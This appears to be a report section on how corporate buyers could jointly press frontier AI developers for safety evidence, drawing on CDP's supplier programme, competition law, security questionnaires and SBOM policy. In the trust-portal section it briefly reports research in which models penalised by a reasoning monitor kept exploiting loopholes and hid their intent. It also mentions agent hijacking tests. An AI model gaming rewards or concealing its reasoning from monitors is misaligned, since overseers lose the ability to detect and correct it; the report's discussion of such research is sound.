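Companies sometimes act together to ask suppliers about harm to other people. The closest tested precedent outside computing is the supply-chain programme of CDP, a non-profit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project. Large purchasers pay to join and choose which of their suppliers CDP should ask about emissions, water use and other environmental matters. CDP gives suppliers a standard questionnaire, with some extra questions for particular purchasers, and one response can serve many purchasers.

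Nineteen purchasers took part in the programme in 2008, according to CDP's *The power of supply chains to change the world*. By 2020 there were 154, with combined yearly purchases of $4.3 trillion, according to CDP's *Transparency to Transformation* (2021), which also gives the number of suppliers that answered in each year up to then. CDP Turkey has the figures for 2021.

| Year | Suppliers asked | Suppliers that answered | Response rate |
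|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2,318 | 634 | 27% |
| 2009 | 1,402 | 710 | 51% |
| 2012 | 6,215 | 2,415 | 39% |
| 2016 | 8,298 | 4,366 | 53% |
| 2020 | 15,637 | 8,098 | 52% |
| 2021 | 23,487 | more than 11,400 | about 49% |

CDP has written that the response rate "soared" from 27% to 53% between 2008 and 2019. Nearly all of that rise came in the first year, when purchasers asked far fewer suppliers. The rate then dipped as the programme expanded, and settled at about half. That is still respectable, since purchasers kept adding suppliers and the number of answers grew more than tenfold. But the response rate did not keep rising as more purchasers joined.

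Individual purchasers can do much better. Lenovo, the computer maker, which also gives suppliers training and one-to-one meetings, had a 98% response rate in 2024. In *Engaging Supply Chains in Climate Change*, Jira and Toffel (2013) studied the programme's requests to thousands of suppliers in 49 countries. Suppliers were more likely to share information when more of their buyers asked for it and when those buyers seemed committed to using it. Suppliers in more profitable industries, or in countries that regulated greenhouse gases, were also more likely to answer. The same factors were associated with fuller answers and a greater willingness to make them public.

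These are associations, and suppliers that receive many requests may differ in other ways from those that receive few. Still, they suggest that an AI coalition should get many members to ask, and that its members should show developers how the answers will affect their purchases. Jira and Toffel's finding on regulation also suggests that laws such as California's might make developers more willing to answer buyers, even on matters the law doesn't cover.

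The threat behind CDP's requests seems to be weak. In a 2019 poll, 73% of the programme's members expected to drop suppliers over poor environmental performance. But a working paper by Bonetti, En, Kadach and Ormazabal, described in IESE Insight's *How voluntary disclosures can make supply chains more sustainable*, found that the probability of a customer ending its relationship with an unresponsive supplier rose by 1.4% after a request. Whether this means 1.4 percentage points or a 1.4% increase in an already small risk, it is far below the 10% used earlier to work out when a developer would disclose.

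Suppliers nevertheless complied 52% of the time in that study, and their emissions later fell by about 2.5%. So a request can have some effect even when hardly any buyers carry out a threat. *The Effect of Customer Demand for Carbon Disclosures along Supply Chains* (Deng, 2025) also found that suppliers' direct emissions fell relative to those of similar suppliers after their customers joined the programme. The effect was stronger where the customers had more bargaining power.

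Deng's finding is discouraging for an AI coalition. Many of CDP's suppliers are small companies for which one large customer is very important. One firm of about 400 employees answered a customer's request by saying that greenhouse gas emissions did not apply to it because it owned no greenhouses. A frontier developer, by contrast, knows far more about its product than its customers do, and in 2026 it could often sell its capacity to someone else.

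CDP's members also had a reason to ask suppliers for data, because many companies publish estimates of their supply chain emissions and need suppliers' data to produce them. AI buyers lack that reason, since nobody expects a bank to publish an estimate of the catastrophic risk from the AI models it buys.

The programme has recently shrunk. CDP's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) records more than 330 purchasers asking over 62,000 suppliers in 2024. CDP's *Keeping Pace* (2026) reports that just over 270 purchasers asked about 45,000 in 2025. CDP does not explain the fall, but plausible causes include technical problems that disrupted the 2024 reporting round and some governments' moves to relax their climate disclosure rules.

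### What competition law allows

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can usually refuse to buy from anyone, but companies that agree to refuse together are engaging in a group boycott, and courts condemn some boycotts without examining their effects. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court said it had generally reserved this treatment for firms with market power that boycott suppliers or customers to keep them from dealing with a competitor. Buyers who only want test results have no competitor to exclude, so a court would probably weigh the benefits of their agreement against the harm to competition. The legal risk would be greater if the coalition included Google or Microsoft, which buy or resell other developers' models and also sell their own.

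A worthy purpose does not exempt a boycott from antitrust law. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington, D.C. lawyers who had refused new court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would improve the defence of poor clients, but the Court treated the refusal as price-fixing. Buyers can also break the law by agreeing on the price they will pay. A coalition that asks for safety evidence should therefore keep discounts out of the discussion, which would also help prevent the developer from offering a discount instead of the evidence.

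The dentists' case also limits what developers can do in response. The dentists had agreed to withhold X-rays that insurers wanted for checking claims, and the Court found the agreement illegal. Frontier developers that agreed among themselves to ignore a coalition's questions would run a similar risk, although each could refuse on its own.

American courts are fairly tolerant of joint purchasing because it can lower costs. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a purchasing cooperative of office-supply retailers had expelled a member. The Supreme Court would not treat the expulsion as automatically illegal without proof that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. A safety coalition with a large enough share of demand to influence a developer would therefore also face closer scrutiny from courts.

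Standard-setting carries its own legal risks. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code, and the Supreme Court held that they could be sued for it. An AI buyers' standard would invite the same complaint if one developer helped to write it and only that developer could produce the interpretability evidence the standard required.

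Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those whose benefits are large enough and reach consumers. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission considers joint purchasing unlikely to cause concern if the members together hold no more than 15% of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. The Commission also accepts standards that anyone can help to write through an open procedure, that companies can use on fair terms and that nobody has to follow. A pledge that obliges its members to boycott developers that fall short would not fit that description.

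The safest design under both systems is a common questionnaire. The members agree on the questions, any developer can answer them, and each member decides alone whether to buy. Members can choose the questions through an open process and have an independent body collect the answers, so that they don't learn one another's prices or purchasing plans. A member can still tell a developer that it won't buy without an answer, if it makes that decision itself. CDP's programme works much like this. Legal risk grows as members agree on a minimum score, which developers to exclude, or a date for all of them to stop buying, although these commitments would do the most to stop free-riding.

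Companies are also unsure what antitrust law allows. In December 2024, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had acknowledged that it could benefit consumers. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked regulators that year to explain what safety coordination the law allows, and argues that even an unfounded fear of an antitrust case can deter developers from useful cooperation. Buyers' lawyers could easily react the same way.

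### How the Net-Zero Banking Alliance came apart

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance shows how much damage an untested legal accusation can do. Banks launched it in 2021 with United Nations support, and its members committed to aligning their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050. According to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025), it had nearly 150 members at its peak and began losing them in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. About 120 remained, according to Trellis' *Net Zero Banking Alliance folds, marking a new phase for climate finance* (2025). On October 3, 2025, they announced that the alliance would stop work immediately.

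Accounts of the cause differ. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) links the departures to political pressure and to allegations by some US lawmakers that membership breached antitrust rules. Carbon Brief's *Banking alliance folds* quotes the Financial Times, which reported threats of litigation alleging collusion, but also members' failure to meet the alliance's ambitious objectives. Activists blamed the banks, which were still investing heavily in fossil fuels. The alliance's spokesperson told ESG Dive (2025) that members had voted to move to a model based on guidance, which banks can follow without being members.

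The sequence of events suggests that the threats mattered. Banks with business in the United States were exposed to them, and the most prominent banks left early. But a bank that already found its climate commitments expensive would have welcomed a legal reason to leave, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much this contributed. No court had ruled the alliance illegal, so its members left over a legal risk that might never have materialised.

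CDP's programme lost less in the same political climate. The number of participating purchasers fell by nearly a fifth between 2024 and 2025, but the programme continued. The comparison is rough, because buying and lending are different businesses and CDP's members risked less. But a purchaser could leave CDP's programme without weakening a promise the others had made, whereas the banks' alliance had made a collective commitment that its critics could attack. An AI coalition built around a conditional pledge would be closer to the banks' position, particularly if its largest members did a lot of business with a government that disliked its aims.

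### What private coalitions ask for now

As of December 2026, none of the best-known private groups that help companies vet AI suppliers appears to be making a joint demand for safety evidence from frontier developers. The GovAI Coalition asks AI vendors shared questions, but its members are public agencies.

The Data & Trusted AI Alliance, previously the Data & Trust Alliance, seems the most likely candidate to coordinate buyers. Law360's *CEO-Led Consortium Releases Framework For Procuring AI* describes it as a non-profit led by chief executives. Its AI Vendor Assessment Framework is meant to help companies question suppliers of generative AI. According to the announcement on Business Wire, the framework covers risks such as privacy, intellectual property and transparency, as well as business matters such as integration costs and the supplier's stability. "Transparency" might include safety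 tests, but the announcement doesn't mention them. It also presents the framework as a tool for buyers, with no threat to stop buying from developers that don't answer.

Financial companies have their own shared questionnaire, the *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment* (2024). FS-ISAC, an organisation through which they share information about cyber threats, released it to help them assess and select vendors. Each institution first rates how risky its planned use of AI is. The rating determines which of three levels of checks to make and which default questions to send, and the institution can change the questions. Because each institution decides for itself how much risk to accept and which vendors to choose, the design should raise few antitrust concerns. For the same reason, a developer may receive a different version from every institution, and it loses at most one customer by refusing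 to answer one of them.

FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, publishes a catalogue of generative AI risks and the controls banks can apply. The catalogue helps banks manage their own AI systems but contains no collective demand on the developers of the underlying models. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has a standard model card on which the maker of a medical AI tool can describe its intended use, performance and known limits. The card is useful to a hospital choosing a tool. But if the maker built the tool on a frontier model, it can describe how well the tool reads scans without finding out whether that model could help someone build a weapon.

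JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, has gone further in public than most buyers, though it has acted alone. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, the bank's chief information security officer, Opet (2025), complained that software companies were rushing out features at the expense of security. He asked them for continuous evidence that their security controls worked, instead of annual compliance checks. He also urged other companies to reject insecure ways of connecting outside software to their systems. This is close to a call for joint refusal, but the letter did not commit companies to acting together. Opet described AI as spreading existing security risks faster, and he did not ask for any evidence about the safety of models.

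The bank's later demands are similar. The December 2025 changes to JPMorgan Chase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) added a duty to keep a list of software components and several new security measures, but nothing specific to AI models. In February 2026, the bank wrote to its AI suppliers. Fox (2026), in *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws*, asked them to design systems that don't mislead people into thinking they are dealing with a human. Fox also asked that the systems be able to label AI-generated content, keep records, allow human oversight and support CE marking, which signals conformity with EU product rules. Fox explained that the bank relied on these features to meet its own legal obligations. A developer could provide all of them without disclosing any safety test results to the bank.

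## Shared questionnaires and why the answers lose value

A shared questionnaire is a standard set of questions that many buyers agree to use, so a supplier can answer once. Software buyers have used such forms for about twenty years, mostly to find out whether suppliers will protect the buyers' data. A coalition that wanted safety evidence from frontier developers would probably start with something similar, since it carries less legal risk than a joint refusal to buy.

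### From dispatch to decision

The process usually begins when a department wants a new product. The buyer's risk staff estimate how much damage a failure or a break-in at the supplier could do, and send a questionnaire if the risk looks serious. Several people at the supplier work on the form, because the person who knows how the company encrypts data rarely knows how it vets its staff. An analyst at the buyer then reads the answers, asks about gaps and may want the supplier to fix some of them before the contract starts. Someone then has to accept the remaining risk.

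In the City of San Antonio's *IT Security Cloud Questionnaire* (2023), the supplier answers the questions and the city's security chief makes a recommendation, but the "business owner" accepts the final report. The business owner may well be the person who wanted the product.

Supplier reviews are slow. For ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), the Ponemon Institute surveyed 1,465 people who work on supplier risk. Of these, 63% said a single review took their team more than 40 hours, and 60% typically waited four months or longer for a supplier's answers. ProcessUnity sells software for managing such reviews, so it benefits if the process looks broken. Many buyers apparently don't wait for reviews to finish. Only 16% said suppliers completed at least 90% of the necessary fixes before starting work, and 18% said suppliers completed none.

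### SIG, CAIQ and HECVAT

The oldest of the three main shared forms is the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG), which the organisation Shared Assessments developed in 2005, according to Lee's *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025). The SIG is a library of questions. Buyers choose the topics and level of detail, and can build different versions for suppliers that pose different risks. The 2026 edition added references to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* (2025) presents this as a way to assess suppliers' oversight of data collection, model training, deployment and monitoring, but a supplier can describe that oversight without giving any test results.

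The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security standards, publishes the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ). It has yes-or-no questions about a cloud service's controls (safeguards such as encryption or limits on who can open a file). Suppliers can explain each answer and post the completed form in STAR, the Alliance's public registry, so buyers can read it without asking the supplier.

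The Cloud Security Alliance has extended its questionnaire to AI with the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), which covers governance, security, privacy and resilience, and gives suppliers space to justify their answers and provide evidence. According to the audit firm Coalfire, it is based on 243 controls. A developer could truthfully answer yes to one of the Alliance's sample questions, "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", without revealing anything about how its model behaves.

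Universities have had their own form, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), since 2016. Volunteers maintain it with EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, and two partner organisations. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025) describes the current version, which added questions about privacy and a product's AI components. A supplier completes the form once a year and can send the same copy to any institution. Some answers count for more in the score, and a university can mark particular items as "non-negotiable". This brings HECVAT closer to a procurement requirement than the other two forms, though each university still makes its own decision.

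Shared answers can also become outdated quickly. For several years, universities could look up completed forms in a central index. According to EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations*, the organisers retired the index in July 2025, when many of the forms had become outdated. Frontier developers may release several models in a year, so an annual form could easily describe a model a customer no longer uses.

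Other groups have equivalents, such as the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet and the self-assessment form that card networks use with merchants.

### What sharing saves

If 500 buyers each send their own form to the same 200 suppliers, the suppliers have to complete 100,000 forms. If every buyer accepts the same form, they complete 200. But each buyer that keeps its own form adds as much work for each supplier as all the sharing buyers put together, so if 40% of buyers do this, the total is still about 40,000.

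Lee estimates that a questionnaire takes 5 to 15 hours to complete. At ten hours each, the work looks like this:

| Buyers that keep their own form | Forms per supplier | Forms in total | Hours per supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| 40% | 201 | 40,200 | 2,010 |
| 10% | 51 | 10,200 | 510 |
| 0% | 1 | 200 | 10 |

The only figures on how many buyers use shared questionnaires come from an old survey whose sponsor had a commercial interest in the results. *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020*, by RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, presents a survey of 154 people who managed supplier risk, about two-thirds of them in finance. RiskRecon sells security ratings as a supplement or alternative to questionnaires, and many respondents had attended its workshops. Only 16.5% used an industry-standard questionnaire without changes, while about 42% had modified one and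 another 42% had written their own.

With 83.5% of buyers wanting something different, the 200 suppliers would still complete nearly 84,000 forms. The burden is lighter than that total implies, because a supplier can reuse answers when a buyer has only modified a standard questionnaire. If a modified form takes a quarter of the usual time, sharing cuts the work roughly in half. EDUCAUSE reduces the overlap further by telling suppliers that many universities will consider a CAIQ and that most will accept a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report. For that report, an independent auditor examines how a company's controls worked over a period of time.

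The imbalance is greater for frontier developers, because a few of them serve thousands of customers. If each of the 11,900 customers that spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic sent a form that took ten hours to complete, the company would need about 60 full-time employees to answer them all.

With a shared questionnaire, each of the 500 buyers still has to assess 200 sets of answers, unless the buyers pool that work too.

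Overlapping requests also lead to questionnaire fatigue, in which suppliers answer more slowly and less well as they receive more questionnaires. ProcessUnity reports that, on average, 27% of a company's suppliers never respond. Of the companies with a backlog of reviews, 64% blamed unresponsive suppliers, although slightly more blamed their own lack of staff, money or technology. Fatigue would explain the missing responses, but so would suppliers' indifference to small customers or reluctance to put bad answers in writing.

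### Whether buyers believe what they read

In a 2020 survey by RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, 84% of respondents used questionnaires to assess suppliers. When asked about the results, 81% said at least three-quarters of their suppliers passed without exceptions. Yet only 34% believed the answers, and 14% were highly confident that suppliers met the requirements. Trust was no higher for longer questionnaires.

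Given the sponsor and the sample, 34% is a poor estimate for buyers in general. Lee still cited it in 2025, writing for Vanta, which also sells an alternative to questionnaires. The pass rate is more useful evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of questionnaires. If nearly every supplier passes, the answers can do little to help a buyer choose between them.

ProcessUnity's newer survey reports that 53% of companies believed their supplier reviews were effective, only 49% measured whether they were, and 90% had suffered at least one breach or security incident through a supplier in the past year. ProcessUnity takes the last figure as a sign that the reviews are failing, but that doesn't follow, because we don't know how many incidents there would have been without them. The figure is also much higher than in the 2020 survey, where 9% of respondents reported a supplier-related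 breach over a longer period and another 30% declined to answer. Differences in wording and in who answered probably explain much of the gap, so neither survey is a good guide to whether questionnaires prevent breaches.

### How an answer becomes uninformative

A question is useful if good and bad suppliers would answer it differently. Suppose 70% of suppliers have good security, and 95% of them answer yes to a question. Of the suppliers with bad security, 85% also answer yes. A yes should then raise a buyer's confidence that a supplier has good security from 70% to 72%. A no would lower it to 44%, but only 8% of suppliers would answer no.

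Answers to yes-or-no questions often have little value because they show only whether a process exists. In the *Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire v4.0.2* (2023), Google Cloud answered yes when asked whether it had defined and implemented security metrics that fit its business objectives and legal obligations. Almost any large company would give the same answer. RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute similarly argue that suppliers are probably looking for software flaws and fixing them, but that a buyer needs to know how well they do it.

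The same thing would happen with a question such as "Do you test your models for hijacking before release?" Every frontier developer could say yes, even if its test was as weak as the one behind Claude Code's 0.00% hijacking rate. A buyer would learn much more by asking for the method and the number of failures.

Suppliers have little reason to volunteer details, since a vague answer is safer for them than a frank or false one. The buyer could reject a vague answer, but the department that wants the product would wait longer, and another round of questions might produce nothing better.

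A completed questionnaire may also be all the buyer needs. In the 2020 survey, 62% of respondents said regulatory compliance was the motive for their supplier-risk programme. A bank can show its regulator the questionnaire as proof that it reviewed the supplier, even if the answers are vague. This is superficial compliance, which meets the form of a requirement without supplying the information or conduct it was meant to secure. It doesn't require anyone to lie, and it is most likely where anyone can see that a form is complete but only an expert with time and access can tell whether the answers are any good.

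Most buyers lack that time and access. Answers to these forms are usually self-attestation, a supplier's own signed statement that it meets a requirement, with no outside check. Lee writes that buyers often consider a supplier secure simply because it returned the form. The alternative is third-party assurance, in which someone other than the supplier or the buyer checks the supplier's claims. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* offers both. A supplier reaches Level 1 by publishing its own AI-CAIQ, but needs an independent assessment for Level 2.

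Checking answers also takes staff. The median team in the 2020 survey had two full-time employees, and the median workload was 50 suppliers a year per employee. At 40 hours each, 50 reviews would fill a working year. Staffing limited the work of 57% of respondents, by their own account. Teams that always felt adequately staffed had between five and six high-risk suppliers per employee, compared with 33 in teams that never did. A buyer that wants its staff to scrutinise a frontier developer's answers may therefore have to stop sending questionnaires to suppliers that pose little risk.

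### Software that writes and reads the answers

Companies such as Vanta now sell software that drafts a supplier's answers from its policies and earlier questionnaires. Buyers are automating too. In ProcessUnity's survey, 44% of respondents used AI in their supplier-risk programmes, though only 19% had fully adopted it. One language model can therefore write an answer that another reads, with little human attention to writing or reading it.

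The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) admits that answers in CAIQ self-assessments "vary widely" in quality, and has automated their grading. Its tool, Valid-AI-ted, uses a language model to mark each answer against the Alliance's guidance. The supplier gets the marks privately and, if it passes, a badge for its registry entry. Suppliers that fail can revise their answers and resubmit up to ten times, or without limit if they are Alliance members.

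Some suppliers will use this feedback to improve their security, as the Alliance intends. Others will find it cheaper to improve only the wording. Weak answers could also pass by chance if suppliers keep resubmitting them. A set with a 20% chance of passing each time, independently of earlier attempts, would have an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A more consistent grader would remove the luck, but suppliers would still know which answers to rewrite. They will be more tempted to do so if buyers start to filter suppliers by score, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *Valid-AI-ted* predicts.

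Software could also make the answers more useful by checking them against a 100-page audit report for contradictions, which a team of two rarely has time to do. But a supplier that sends only a questionnaire gives the software nothing to check the answers against.

### Answers that do predict losses

Some questionnaire answers contain useful information. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to its cyber-insurance questionnaire with their insurance claims. Companies that automatically applied secure settings to their servers and other systems were about six times less likely to have had a cyber incident than companies that did not. Well-run companies tend to do many things right, so the settings may not account for the whole difference, but an insurer can still use the answer to predict losses.

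The analysis also supports asking detailed questions. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, made a worthwhile difference only when companies used it for all their sensitive data, remote access and administrator accounts. A company that used it in just one of those places could still have answered yes if asked only whether it had the technology.

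Insurance applicants also have more to lose from a wrong answer. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company's insurance application had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A software buyer can create a similar risk for its supplier by making the answers part of the contract.

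Insurers can compare questionnaire answers with claims records, find out which questions predict losses, and drop the rest. A coalition of AI buyers would start without such a record and would have trouble building one. There are only a few frontier developers, and they replace their models so often that an answer may be obsolete before anyone can compare it with later incidents. The coalition would have to choose questions by judgment, at least at first.

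### One package for every customer

Large suppliers often avoid answering individual questionnaires by publishing a standard package of documents. Google Maps Platform's *SIG questionnaire* page, for example, refers buyers who use the SIG to a completed CAIQ. Google Cloud lets customers download audit reports and works with outside firms that assess its services and share the results with many buyers.

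This would also suit a buyer coalition, except that the supplier chooses what to include. As a buyer, Google asks for more. It sends suppliers one questionnaire on their general security practices and another on the specific project, records the problems they must fix, and may ask for the results of a recent penetration test, in which outside specialists try to break in. A small customer would struggle to get Google to meet the same demands.

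### What the developers' trust portals contain

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer business customers a standard package of security documents. Much of it is available through trust portals, websites where a supplier posts its documents and customers can request the confidential ones. The table combines the credentials listed by OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, Anthropic and Google Cloud with the companies' entries in the STAR registry. Google's credentials are those of Gemini for Google Cloud, except the CAIQ, which covers Google's cloud platform.

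| Document | Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Controls that protect customers' data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Management of information security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ISO 27701 certificate | Management of privacy | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| ISO 42001 certificate | Management of AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CAIQ in the STAR registry | Cloud security, by self-assessment | Yes | No | Yes |

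These documents are useful to a company that is about to send its client files to a developer. Most are based on independent audits, unlike many test results in system cards. But the documents don't describe how a model behaves.

The ISO 42001 certificate comes closest, because it shows that an auditor found a system for managing AI risks and people responsible for running it. However, the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*. A developer could hold the certificate whether attackers hijacked its agent in one of a thousand attempts or in half of them.

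The front page of OpenAI's *Trust Portal* is mostly about security audits, including a SOC 2 report for the year to June 2026. It has no system cards, but it links to one piece of safety research, in which OpenAI used a language model to read other models' written reasoning and catch them exploiting loopholes. When the researchers penalised models for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. The finding matters to anyone who relies on such monitoring, but it isn't a test result for the product a customer is buying. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) checks eight business products against three audit standards, all for security or privacy.

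Anthropic also separates the two subjects. Its *System trust reporting* describes the company's trust center as an overview of its "commitment to compliance and security" and lists updates on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks, under a separate heading.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has an AI-CAIQ in its STAR registry entry. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) contains only an ISO 42001 certificate, and the Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) contains only the older cloud questionnaire. The form is suitable for both companies, since the Alliance's guidance on the underlying controls has a part for companies that provide models. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, was the first company to submit both an AI-CAIQ and an ISO 42001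 certificate, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025).

Safety evidence is mostly in the developers' system cards. Anyone can read these, but a procurement analyst working through a list of security documents may never open them. The developers probably arranged their portals around what customers usually request. If so, a coalition could start with the easy step of asking each developer to add the current system card to its package, along with the methods and failure rates behind the tests that matter to businesses.

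At least one shared questionnaire already covers model safety. The OECD runs the Hiroshima reporting framework for the G7 countries and invites AI developers to explain in their own words how they identify and manage risks. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes answers from OpenAI, which names the government institutes and independent laboratories that have tested its models. This answer is far more specific than a yes, and buyers can look up the testers' findings. But OpenAI refers readers to its system cards for the results, and its example is o1, a model from 2024.

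## What US software bill-of-materials mandates produced

Questionnaire answers are hard to use partly because only an expert can tell a good one from a vague one. A software bill of materials (SBOM) should be easier to check because it is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. A program can spot missing entries and compare the rest with other records. The US government began promoting SBOMs in 2021, backed by the purchasing power of every federal agency. The results suggest what AI buyers might get if they asked for safety evidence in a standard format.

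### What an SBOM contains

Programmers build most software partly from components that other people wrote. Suppose a hospital buys a web portal for its patients, and the vendor built it with three free libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, use React, Lodash and Axios as their example of what an SBOM might list. The main part of the portal's SBOM could look like this:

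| Component | Version | Identifier | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| React | 18.2.0 | pkg:npm/react@18.2.0 | Included in the portal |
| Lodash | 4.17.20 | pkg:npm/lodash@4.17.20 | Included in the portal |
| Axios | 1.6.0 | pkg:npm/axios@1.6.0 | Included in the portal |

The US Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) lists seven pieces of information every SBOM should have. Five describe each component: its supplier, its name, its version, any other identifiers, and the software that includes it. The other two are who compiled the SBOM and when. Components can also have components of their own. For example, the Axios library relies on a smaller library called follow-redirects, so a complete SBOM for software that uses Axios would list follow-redirects as an indirect component.

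In 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in Lodash that could let an attacker run commands on a server. Lodash's maintainers fixed it in version 4.17.21. A hospital with SBOMs for all its software could search them for older versions of Lodash, find the affected software within minutes and ask its vendor for an update. Without SBOMs, it would have to ask every vendor whether it used Lodash and wait for the answers. Many organisations were in that position in December 2021, when researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a serious flaw in the logging component Log4j. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (Novikov, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) uses Log4Shell as its main example of why SBOMs matter.

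The search works well only if the SBOM gives exact versions. Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up setuptools, a common Python component, in a public database of flaws. The database returned two known flaws for version 77.0.3 but six when the search left out the version number, and a buyer could not have told which of the six applied. Even an exact match doesn't prove that a product is vulnerable, because the portal might never use the faulty part of Lodash.

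### From an executive order to an optional contract term

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on May 12, 2021, after attackers broke into federal agencies through an update to SolarWinds' network software. The order told the Department of Commerce to define the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM). Two months later, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a document listing seven fields. NTIA wrote that the document should not be read as creating new federal requirements.

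The requirements came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that OMB's memorandum M-22-18 required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from software producers that they followed federal guidance on secure development. The memorandum allowed but did not require agencies to ask for a software bill of materials (SBOM).

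| Date | Document | Self-attestation | SBOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Executive Order 14028 | Guidance to follow | Commerce to define minimum contents |
| September 2022 | OMB memorandum M-22-18 | Mandatory | Each agency decides |
| June 2023 | OMB memorandum M-23-16 | Mandatory, from the producer of the finished product | Each agency decides |
| March 2024 | Common attestation form | One form for all agencies | Each agency decides |
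| January 2026 | OMB memorandum M-26-05 | Each agency decides | Each agency decides |

No general duty to provide SBOMs ever took effect, although researchers often describe this history as an SBOM mandate. Xia, Bi and colleagues (2023), for example, write in *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* that the 2021 order obliged every company trading with the US government to provide them. The attestation did have some force, because if a producer couldn't sign, an agency had to ask OMB for more time to keep using the product.

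The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) developed the common form with OMB. The form had been available for less than two years when OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026. OMB director Vought (2026) wrote in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* that the policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He added that it had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware.

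The criticism about compliance fits the attestation better than the SBOM, because a producer could sign the attestation form without giving the agency anything to examine, while an SBOM gives the agency data to search. Vought's memorandum suggests that agencies may want a contract term requiring an up-to-date SBOM on request, so the formal rule on SBOMs hardly changed. But suppliers can no longer count on every agency accepting a single form, and they may now face different demands from each one. Covington's lawyers write that it's unclear whether agencies will develop their own processes, or how quickly.

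Supporters of SBOMs had already answered much of this criticism. The Department of Commerce argued in 2021 that "starting today is better than waiting for perfection", because better tools and fuller data would follow. In Xia and colleagues' survey, 86% of respondents agreed that the benefits of SBOMs outweighed the costs, and 8% disagreed. But the survey had only 65 respondents and excluded people unfamiliar with SBOMs, who might have been less enthusiastic.

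CISA also kept promoting SBOMs after the withdrawal. In July 2026 it joined the National Security Agency, the FBI and 15 foreign bodies in publishing a new list of minimum contents for an SBOM. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) recommends that organisations request SBOMs and calls them a necessary step towards well-informed security decisions. Neither this document nor Vought's memorandum measures how much SBOMs cost or how many attacks they prevent, so the word "unproven" is hard to dispute. It is also hard to dispute that OMB gave the policy little time to show results.

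### How complete the files were

In *Are SBOMs good enough for government work?*, Chainguard, which sells secured software packages, tested whether SBOMs contained the seven minimum elements. Its researchers ran four SBOM tools on 1,000 popular software images from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run programs, and produced about 3,000 SBOMs. Only 1% contained all seven elements, and the best tool had a success rate of 3%. Suppliers' names were the most common omission, and about a third of the SBOMs failed to give a name or version for every component.

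This test was demanding because a single blank entry would fail an SBOM. In Novikov and colleagues' own sample, the median SBOM listed 93 components. If each component had a 99% chance of being complete, independently of the others, an SBOM of that length would pass only 39% of the time. Chainguard's researcher warned against dismissing SBOMs as immature, because most of the files still contained plenty of useful information.

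Bhuiyan and colleagues tested the SBOMs that GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, now generates automatically. They downloaded SBOMs for 10,000 popular projects, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages. None met the minimum, because GitHub's tool never fills in the supplier. Every SBOM did give the names and identifiers of the main components, its own author and the date. For Swift projects, 99% of SBOMs gave a version for every directly included component, compared with only 30% for Python projects.

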